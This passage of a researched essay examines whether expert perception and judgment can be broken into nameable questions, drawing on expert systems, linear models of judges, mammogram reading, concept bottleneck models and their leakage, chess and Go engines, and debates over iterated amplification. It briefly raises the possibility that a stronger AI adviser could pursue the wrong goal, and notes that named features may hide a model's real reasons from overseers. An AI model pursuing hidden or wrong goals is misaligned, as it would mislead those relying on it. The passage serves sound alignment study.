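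Getting the rules was slow, and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this stage the bottleneck of the approach. Keeping them correct also took a lot of work. The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and it was a commercial success on a task that people could specify very clearly. Even so, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that it had about 6,200 rules and that its maintainers expected to change around half of them every year. Because rules affect one another, fixing one case could spoil others. Expert systems also often failed badly on cases just outside those their developers had anticipated, where a human expert would at least have noticed that something was odd.

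Some of the difficulty came from relying on experts to state the rules. *Learning by being told and learning from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One set came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a learning program produced the other from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new cases, the expert's rules ranked the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules did so more than 97% of the time. People could read both sets, so the knowledge could be put into words even though the expert had not fully done so.

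### Predicting the expert without asking

Researchers have asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights estimated from their actual judgments. A 1971 review found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson point out that almost all these studies also found some agreement, which they attribute to professionals remembering what their training had told them to weigh. Researchers have also tried to copy experts' judgments without asking for reasons. If they can estimate the weights from past judgments, they don't need the experts' own account of them.

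Take an invented admissions tutor who scores applicants out of 100 after seeing an exam mark E and a reference mark R, both out of ten:

| Applicant | Exam mark | Reference mark | Tutor's score | Model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6 | 5 | 58 | 60 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 72 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 68 | 66 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 74 | 76 |

Raising the exam mark from 6 to 8 adds 14 points when the reference is weak and 6 when it is strong. The average is 10, or 5 points per mark. Raising the reference from 5 to 8 adds 10 points in one case and 2 in the other, an average of 6, or 2 points per mark. The line that fits the tutor's scores best is therefore

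score = 20 + 5E + 2R

The model misses each score by two points. The tutor may have been inconsistent, or may have noticed something true that the model leaves out, such as that a good reference matters less when the exam mark is already high. We can compare the tutor's scores and the model's with how the students later perform to see whether the tutor's departures from the model made the scores more accurate.

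In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinical psychologists with linear models of their judgments. The psychologists had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments correlated 0.28 on average with the actual diagnoses. The models, fitted only to the psychologists' judgments, averaged 0.31.

A model of a judge can predict better than the judge because it applies the same weights every time. If the judge's departures from the model are pure noise, the judge's accuracy equals the model's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between judge and model. For example, if the model correlates 0.50 with the outcome and 0.80 with the judge, the judge correlates only 0.40 with the outcome. For the judge to be more accurate than the model in this example, the departures would have to correlate more than about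 0.17 with the outcome.

Two meta-analyses suggest that this result is common: *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008), which covered 249 judgment tasks, and *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016). In both, models of judges were on average more accurate than the judges. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear sign that it mattered whether the judge was an expert or a novice.

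*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), by Robyn Dawes, gives a good reason to doubt that the intuition was a weighted sum, even though a weighted sum matched it well. Dawes kept the direction of each weight in models like Goldberg's but chose its size at random. For the psychiatric diagnoses, these random models had an average correlation of 0.30, almost as high as the models of the psychologists. Equal weights did better, at 0.34, and weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. If almost any weights with the right signs work about as well as the judge's, a good match is little evidence of how the judge thinks. The results do suggest that whatever the judges added to a simple sum did not help on balance.

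The models also need someone to choose the inputs and often someone to measure them. Hillel Einhorn showed how much this can matter in *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972). Pathologists examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, rated several features and gave an overall verdict on how severe the disease was. The verdicts hardly correlated with how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings did predict survival. The pathologists could see things that mattered but were bad at combining them. This is encouraging for question decomposition, which could have experts rate the features and other people or a formula combine the ratings. But the formula's weights came from records of how long patients had lived, and similar records might not exist for a decomposed question.

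### Where intuition deserves trust

Most of these victories over experts come from fields where the experts were not very accurate. Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the quick decisions of fire commanders, tried to settle their differences about intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition should be trusted only if the surroundings are regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

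People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

Clinical psychologists and admissions officers seldom find out promptly whether they were right, and the outcomes they predict depend on much that isn't in any file. So a simple sum that predicts better than they do has not matched the kind of skill that a chess master or a good chick sexer has. But a skill learned under good conditions can still be put into words. The main cue in chick sexing turned out to be one contrast in shape, even though trainees had experts check their birds and professionals who disagreed about a chick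 cut it open to find out.

Skills were easiest to put into words when they depended mostly on a few features and someone could show where to look. Examples include the nurses' warning signs, MYCIN's infections and the most common chicks, as well as tasks such as configuring a computer, where the company that makes the parts can say which combinations will work. Rare cases took longest to put into words, because each one may need its own rule. Early learning was also hard to describe, because participants in the sugar factory and grammar experiments could act on what they remembered before they could generalise from it.

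Most of these successes also involved few inputs, such as one bump, 11 test scores, or a patient's laboratory results. Biederman and Shiffrar end with another example, a single sentence about the back of the turret that separates three Warsaw Pact tanks from four NATO ones. They acknowledge that some categories may have no such contrast. Someone would then have to compare each new object with remembered examples or weigh many cues at once.

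## Can perceptual judgment be replaced by questions about visible features?

One researcher told WBUR (2016) that radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) often say they "just know it's bad" when an image comes up. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested this feeling on 49 breast specialists. In one of its four experiments, 15 radiologists saw 120 images of a single breast for half a second each. A third of the images showed a subtle abnormality, a third came from healthy women, and a third showed the lesion-free breast of a woman whose other breast had a lesion. After each image, the radiologists clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality and rated how normal the breast looked.

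The researchers measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and grows as the ratings of normal and abnormal images overlap less. With equal numbers of each and no bias towards either answer, the proportion of correct judgments is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The radiologists scored 1.16 on breasts with a lesion, or about 72% correct, and 0.59 on the lesion-free breasts of women with cancer, or about 62%. When they clicked to mark the lesions, they did no better than chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people without medical training could not do the task.

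A checklist for mammograms would cover lumps, distorted tissue, specks of calcium and differences between the two breasts. For the lesion-free breast, the correct answer to the questions about lesions is no, and the radiologists had no second breast to compare it with. Dense tissue is a known risk factor, but the radiologists' ratings hardly correlated with density (r = 0.06). Someone who answered every question correctly would therefore call this breast normal and miss what the radiologists had noticed.

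The judgment can still be split by area. Evans and colleagues showed other radiologists small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. For patches without a lesion, d′ was 0.33 to 0.40. If eight such patches gave independent evidence, their combined d′ would be √8 times as high, or about 0.9 to 1.1, which is enough to account for the results with whole breasts. So a group could divide the image and pool their answers, but only a specialist could judge whether the tissue in each patch looks abnormal.

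Researchers have begun to describe what the specialists see. The specialists performed almost as well when Evans and colleagues removed the coarse detail from the images, but much worse when they removed the fine detail, so the signal seems to be a fine texture spread through the breast. Someone may eventually describe it in words, as two outsiders did for the bump that chick sexers look for.

A radiologist's first impression is also a weak signal. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) included mammograms of women who later developed cancer, taken when no sign of it was visible even in hindsight. The typical radiologist would rate such an image as more suspicious than a normal one about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*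 reports poor agreement between radiologists, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A tree of questions that ignored first impressions would lose some useful information, but much less than one that skipped the slow, explicit search for lesions.

### Making a network answer through named features

Engineers can build a similar checklist into a neural network. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image x on a list of features that people have named, and then works out its answer from those scores alone:

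scores = g(x), answer = f(scores)

The design resembles a question tree with two levels. The function g answers questions such as "Is the wing red?", and f combines the answers without access to the picture.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared such models with unrestricted networks on two tasks. In one, the bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The best had a typical error of 0.418, slightly lower than the unrestricted network's 0.441. Correcting two of the ten features by hand reduced the error to about 0.3.

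The other task was to identify which of 200 bird species a photograph showed, using 112 yes-or-no features. The unrestricted network got 17.5% of the photographs wrong. The bottleneck model got 24.0% wrong when its two parts were trained separately and 19.9% wrong when they were trained together.

The knee task was unusually favourable to the bottleneck, so these results may understate how much accuracy it loses on other tasks. Radiologists grade severity by looking at these same features, so the questions nearly defined the answer. Birdwatchers have no such definition for most species. Training both parts together also lets the feature scores shift towards whatever helps to identify the species, which may be why joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

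More recent comparisons show that the accuracy lost by using a bottleneck model depends heavily on the networks involved. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottleneck models that used feature lists written by the language model GPT-3 with a simple classifier that used the same image network directly. With an older image network, the direct classifier scored 91.3% on a set of 100 object categories and the paper's improved bottleneck model scored 85.5%. On 365 kinds of scene, such as rooms and landscapes, the direct classifier scored 47.3% and the bottleneck model 35.4%.

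The best combination of newer networks narrowed the gap on the 100 objects to half a percentage point (96.6% versus 96.1%). GPT-3 had supplied the features in each case, so the improvement came from better learned perception.

### Leakage

A feature score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information that the feature's name does not express. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two invented species both have red wings and straight beaks, and differ only in a subtle texture that nobody has named. A network might score four photographs like this:

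| Photograph | Species | "Red wing" score | "Curved beak" score | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

When rounded to yes or no, the scores correctly show that all four birds have red wings and none has a curved beak. These answers are the same for both species, so anyone relying on them could only guess the species. But the rule "choose A if the difference between the wing and beak scores is above 0.65" classifies all four birds correctly, because the network has detected the texture and encoded it in the exact scores.

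If a person looks at photograph 3 and corrects the scores to 1 and 0, the difference becomes 1, and the model changes its answer from B to A, which is wrong. The correction was accurate, but the model was using the scores for something other than their stated meaning.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of leakage as a score carrying more information about the answer than the true feature does. In the example, the true features carry no information about which of the two species is present, while the scores carry one full bit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to training, which rewards each score for predicting its feature but does not penalise it for carrying other information.

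Leakage can let a model classify accurately even when its feature names are irrelevant. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the names with random strings of letters, and then with vocabulary from Roman law, a common type of bottleneck model still classified more than 85% of the objects correctly. In that design, both steps only multiply by a table of weights, which is equivalent to a single step, so the labels in the middle make no difference. With a more complex first step, random words lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The model would still be right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

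One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second step, which works in some tests. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial tasks in which the features carried no information about the answer. Rounding lowered accuracy on these tasks from a high level to about 50%, the correct result for uninformative features. But rounding does little if the yes-or-no answers are based on the wrong evidence.

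Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same feature labels, so if most crows had black wings, all of them were labelled as having black wings. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agree with what people reported seeing in each photograph only 82% of the time. Yet bottleneck models match the labels about 95% of the time. To do that, they have to give the labelled leg colour even for birds whose legs are out of sight, which they can do by recognising the species first. The model then infers some features from the species, although it appears to identify the species from its features.

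When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each feature score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often based its scores for the body, wings and tail on the head.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of features are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model limited to a list without "scales" would struggle to recognise reptiles. He proposes training models to use the extra information while still responding properly when people correct a feature. This is sensible for someone who wants an accurate tool they can correct, but less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know why the model gave its answer, because the named features give only part of the reason.

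### Classifying from written descriptions

A language model can also write the checklist. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each category in a photograph. A network trained on captioned images then measured how well the picture matched each description, and the category with the highest average match was the prediction. This was more accurate than using the category names alone. It also seemed to give reasons for the prediction, since anyone could see which descriptions had matched.

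*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth et al., 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, and accuracy was about as good. Each text still contained the category's name, so the network could recognise a tornado from the word "tornado" whatever came after it. Averaging over many slightly different texts probably made the match more stable. Telling the network the broad category that all the pictures belonged to, such as food, often helped further.

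So most of the measured gain did not depend on the content of the descriptions. Descriptions can still be informative, particularly if whoever writes them has seen the objects. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision model describes ten pictures from each category, and a language model merges the results into one description. But this requires learned perception both to write the description and to compare it with a new picture.

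### Models that question themselves about a picture

Newer vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can write their own subquestions. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one on 500 questions about photographs. When it asked itself subquestions, the model correctly answered 69 questions that the original model had got wrong but missed 42 that the original had got right, a net gain of 27 questions, or 5.4 percentage points.

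Answers to questions that involved counting or identifying materials improved most. Counting suits decomposition because a model can find the objects one at a time and add them up. Answers to questions about colours and activities got worse because the model could already answer these questions in one step, and the extra steps gave it more chances to go wrong. In many of these failures, it found the right answer and then reworded it so that it no longer matched the expected one.

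Sometimes the model did not break the question down. Given "What sport is being played?", it produced the sub-question "What game is this?" Hugh's tower of copies has the same problem if each copy forwards the question unchanged. *PixSearch* (2026), a system that looks up facts about pictures, trains its model to leave some questions whole, including "What kind of sculpture is this?"

A good subquestion is useful only if a model can answer it. In *D-CoDe* (2025), a language model splits a question about a video into parts, and a single vision-language model answers each part from the same compressed video. The subquestions can direct the vision-language model to details it would otherwise overlook, but they don't give it any new visual ability.

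### What happens when people answer the questions

Saralajew and colleagues also ran a test that is much closer to a human question tree. Crowd workers had recorded which features they could see in each bird photograph. The researchers trained simple programs to identify the species from these answers to the 112 questions, without access to the photograph. The best program was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing and more than 70% for bottleneck networks that answer the same questions themselves.

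On this task, a program using ordinary people's answers is roughly half as accurate as the networks. More careful observers with better questions would do better, because only one worker looked at each photograph, some made mistakes, and a "yes" or "no" describes a beak only crudely. But the comparison also overstates what the questions can do on their own, because the program learned from thousands of photographs, already labeled with the correct species, how to combine the answers.

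The knee X-rays are the best case for replacing perceptual judgment with questions, since the profession had already agreed which features determine the grade. Even there, the network had to learn from thousands of images what a narrowed joint looks like, and a person answering the same question would need some training too. The network that compared GPT-3's descriptions with the picture was responsible for nearly all of the success of that method. A tree of questions can cover the texture in a mammogram one patch at a time, but a radiologist has to answer them.

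## Could chess and Go judgment be built from parts that people can name?

For both chess and Go, programmers wrote down what strong players look for in a position, turned it into a formula, and had a computer apply the formula to vast numbers of positions that could arise a few moves later. A chess machine built this way beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Go programs that relied on written knowledge never came close to beating a professional.

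### What players remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered about as many moves as good amateurs and looked about as far ahead. The two groups differed mostly in which moves they thought worth considering.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested the memory of a master, a good club player and a beginner by showing them positions from real games for five seconds each. Out of about 25 pieces, the master put roughly 16 back in the right place, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, although in later experiments masters kept a small advantage even then. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and used the pauses between placements to work out where one group ended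 and the next began.

Simon and a colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups, and some later estimates are higher. The storekeeper's warehouse held about as many items, and a question tree could look up the groups if somebody wrote them down. However, these experiments show which pieces a master sees together, but much less about what the master concludes from seeing them.

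The psychiatrist Eliot Slater warned in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) that skilled chess players use "subtle and complex" concepts, which a programmer would have to reduce to their simplest form.

### Adding up a position

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a way to build chess judgment from nameable parts in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He combined a scoring formula with a search through future moves. The formula, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each doubled, blocked or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

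The small tree of questions at the start gave no final answer because nobody knew how to weigh the separate answers. A formula of this kind supplies the weights. The table applies one to that invented position, where material is equal and White's king is safer. The formula uses Shannon's weights for material and mobility, leaves out his pawn penalties, and adds an invented weight of 0.3 for each pawn sheltering the king.

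| Term | White | Black | Weight | White's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Material | 28 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Legal moves | 34 | 31 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.9** |

White is ahead by nine-tenths of a pawn. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give the formula that the chess site Lichess uses to turn such a lead into a winning percentage. If c is the lead in hundredths of a pawn, then

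win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

which gives White about 58%.

Real programs had many more terms. The University of Vermont reproduces part of the old evaluation in Stockfish, the leading free chess program. This evaluation adds up about ten named quantities for the middle of the game, including mobility, threats, space and the king, each with its own formula. *Evaluation function* mentions king safety and pawn structure as terms that are not simple sums, which makes sense because an exposed king matters much more while the opponent still has a queen.

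Experts named the terms but set their weights by testing. Stockfish's developers play thousands of games between versions of the program and keep the changes that win. A tree of people with only the list of terms would not know whether a sheltering pawn was worth 0.3 or 0.1.

The total can also be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. Just after the capture White's lead is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, but Black then takes the queen and it becomes 1.9 − 9 = −7.1. Shannon's program looks ahead and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that hurts it most:

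value of a move = lowest score among the opponent's replies

So the capture is worth −7.1. If a quiet rook move leaves White with at least 1.1 whatever Black does, the program plays the rook move. The program can continue the same calculation through further moves for as long as time allows, and the formula then has to score only the positions where the calculation stops.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, scored positions on about 8,000 features and examined more than 100 million positions a second. Engines of its generation relied largely on knowledge that expert programmers had put in, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022). So in chess, a tree of small explicit steps did better than the best human judgment. Each step has an explanation, but nobody could read them all. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue would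 examine at least 18 billion positions per move, and a person who scored one position a second without sleeping would need about 570 years to do the same.

### Why the recipe failed in Go

Both games measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, from 2016 and 2017, give ratings for several Go programs and for Fan Hui, a professional who was then European champion:

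| Player | How it judges a position | Elo rating |
|---|---|---:|
| GNU Go | Hand-written rules | 431 |
| Pachi | Random games played to the end | 1,298 |
| Crazy Stone | Random games guided by learned patterns | 1,929 |
| Fan Hui | Human judgment | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Learned networks, random games and search | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, without search | One learned network | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017, with search | The same network and search | 5,185 |

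On these figures, GNU Go would beat Fan Hui less than once in a million games.

Written Go programs also had named terms. *Evaluation function* lists territory, the influence of stones, the number of prisoners, and the life and death of groups. Applying these terms often takes a good player's judgment. Anyone can count chess pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and a group of ten may be worth a great deal or nothing depending on whether the opponent can capture it, which may depend on a stone on the other side of the board. Influence is even harder to judge because it concerns fights that haven't started. The patches of a mammogram raised the same problem, since it was easy to ask whether the tissue looked abnormal but only a specialist could answer.

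Looking ahead couldn't make up for this. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so two moves by each side produce about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Hand-written Go programs were also weak on small boards, where there are far fewer choices, so the number of moves was only part of the problem. A chess program can often search until the captures stop and then count the pieces, but a Go program that stops in the middle of the game still has to judge which groups of stones will live.

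The first big improvement in Go programs came around 2006, when programmers largely stopped trying to make them judge who was ahead in an unfinished game. Instead, the programs played many random games from the current position to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and preferred moves that led to more wins. A large group of people could follow this procedure with dice, without any feel for Go. This method brought programs up to the level of strong amateurs.

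Go programs reached professional strength only with learned judgment. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first network on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that simulated 100,000 games for each move. With search, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 the following March.

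### How much the named parts left out

Chess programmers could replace Stockfish's evaluation and keep its search, which let them measure what their written terms were missing. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports an August 2020 test of a small neural network whose inputs were basic facts about the position. In 60,000 fast games against the written evaluation, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, an advantage of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 slower games, its advantage was 89 points.

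The gap then widened. Stockfish's developers removed the written evaluation in August 2023, and the project's documentation, in *Syzygy tablebases*, describes it as about 250 points weaker than the network version, against which it would score about 19%. The network version is stronger even though it typically examines half as many positions per second, so its better judgment outweighs the lost calculation. The developers had kept the old code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize", according to their note in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023).

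More calculation could make up some of the difference. If each doubling of calculation time were worth 60 points, to take an illustrative figure, the written version would need a little over four doublings, or about 18 times as long, to catch up. Stockfish with its written terms was already far stronger than any human, so the named parts easily met the accuracy standard, but they were still not competitive.

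But the network's early knowledge came largely from those named parts. Its makers trained it on the scores that Stockfish gave to millions of positions after searching ahead, and Ruoss and colleagues note that those scores came from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. This is very close to amplification and distillation, because search made the written formula stronger and the network learned to predict the result without searching. The network then judged positions better than the formula did. This is probably the best evidence from chess that intuition can develop from parts people have named, although nobody can read the finished network as a list of reasons.

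Only part of the 250 points came this way, because the developers later added training data from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learns by playing itself. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, used more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. It also gave the network new inputs showing which pieces are under threat, a feature that any player could name. Stockfish 18 is up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, but that figure also includes improvements to the search.

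Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position, taking a twentieth of a second for each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these scores. It plays by choosing the legal move with the highest predicted score.

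On Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs. The gap may exist because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, and because programs exploit the network's occasional blunders more effectively. When the network's top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, Stockfish chose among them, because the network otherwise tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. In a tournament between programs, the network was again rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2,711. So the network learned a large part of what the search finds, but not all of it.

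Search also helped networks that were already strong. In the same tournament, adding a search of 400 steps raised the rating of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, from 1,992 to 2,470 and that of Leela from 2,418 to 2,858. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both using search. It also reports that no language model its authors knew of had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, though newer models may have done so since.

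Better networks have reduced the need for search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a 15-layer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by picking its move in one step. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Search is poor at recognising fortresses because, however far it looks ahead, the stronger side still has more pieces and the game is still undecided. The paper's network found the only move that holds the draw and judged the position as drawn. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that he has always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can replace such a deep search.

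### Looking for the knowledge inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. For each concept, such as king safety, they took the network's internal numbers z at one layer and looked for a weighted sum

g(z) = w·z + b

that matched the concept's value across as many as 100,000 positions. They then checked the sum on new positions. If it still matched, that layer contained the information in a simple form.

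They found many human concepts this way. When they predicted the network's evaluations from the difference in pieces alone, the fitted weights moved during training towards the piece values that beginners learn. Material became important first, followed by king safety and mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of the network from different stages of training and described much the same order.

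However, the match with human concepts usually stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 layers. The later layers may be choosing a move or computing features that aren't on the researchers' list. Another method found patterns in those layers, but most of them remain unexplained. A match also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the sum could be detecting something correlated with it.

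Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans might not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a set of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher score at every move t:

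minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers on the preferred and rejected lines. Each v is a candidate concept.

The researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in such positions, and dropped the 97.6% they could not teach it. They also dropped candidates that the network's representation of human games could describe as well as its representation of AlphaZero's own games did.

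Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* names them as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

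| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who had studied unrelated positions. It also tested only the small share of concepts that had already been successfully taught to a network.

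The grandmasters learned entirely from examples, without being given a name or description for any concept, and the method doesn't produce one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back. Several moves later, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

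That explanation is short and any club player can follow it, but it covers only one position, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Similarly, people who learned artificial grammars could point to what made a particular string wrong but couldn't state the general rule. A question tree might be able to use explanations of single positions if a search finds the key moves first. Passing on the general skill is harder, and the grandmasters who partly learned it already had decades of experience.

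### AlphaGo as a model of amplification

Christiano compares amplification to the search in AlphaGo Zero. The network alone has a Go rating of 3,055, slightly above Fan Hui's, and search raises it by more than 2,000 points. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano suggests that if powerful AI turns out to look like AlphaGo Zero, that might go much of the way towards making it aligned.

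Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that search works in AlphaGo because a "crisp formal loss function" keeps it aimed at the right goal. In Go, this function is the rule that decides who has won. He objects that a tree of people would lack such a function.

Suppose an early network greatly overvalues stones in the centre. The search favours positions the network rates highly, so it picks moves that take the centre. If the network learned only from those moves, training could strengthen the mistake. But AlphaGo Zero also learns to predict who won each game, and a player who wastes moves in the centre tends to lose, so the results can correct the mistake.

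Yudkowsky's example is a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Someone could train a second network to start from the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it for 200 more, and repeat. Each round saves time, but the networks never get past the original limit, because nothing outside them shows whether their moves are good.

Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers this way, even if each had little time. He thinks the disagreement is about how far thinking can be split into parts, and wants to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

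Using Go as the model has a related problem. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale and don't separate its capabilities from its goals. Because a stronger Go program is simply a better one, the comparison leaves out the possibility that a stronger adviser could still be pursuing the wrong goal.

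Chess partly supports both sides. Stockfish's first networks learned from the program's own searches and improved on the written formula those searches had used, which is the kind of progress Christiano hopes for. But the developers had tuned that formula by playing games, and they knew the network was better because it won tens of thousands of further games. Even a search that stops before the end of a game relies on weights that came from finished games. A tree working on a question with no final score would need another way to weigh each consideration.

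## What is lost when a translator's task is cut into small questions?

Translation has no final score either, but a question tree could use the judgment of good translators. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that the tree would lose most of that judgment.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai imagines an overseer who translates between two languages better than any machine, so iterated amplification only has to match the machine. But Dai says the overseer's skill may exist only as the strengths of connections deep in a large neural network, here the overseer's brain. The overseer can use that skill only when given the kind of input they learned it from, a sentence and its context. If different people each receive a fragment, none of them gets the input that would bring the right translation to mind.

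The only way Dai could think of to be sure of matching the machine was to have each person act as a "human transistor" or "human neuron". Each would do a small piece of the translation network's arithmetic and ignore everything they knew about either language, including what the words mean.

Christiano replied that people didn't need to copy the network. They could translate by some other method that eventually worked better, and the model in training would learn from that. Dai asked whether Christiano had a method in mind or just expected the tree to find one. Dai suspected that the tree would already have to be smarter than either of them to find one.

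### Christiano's decomposition

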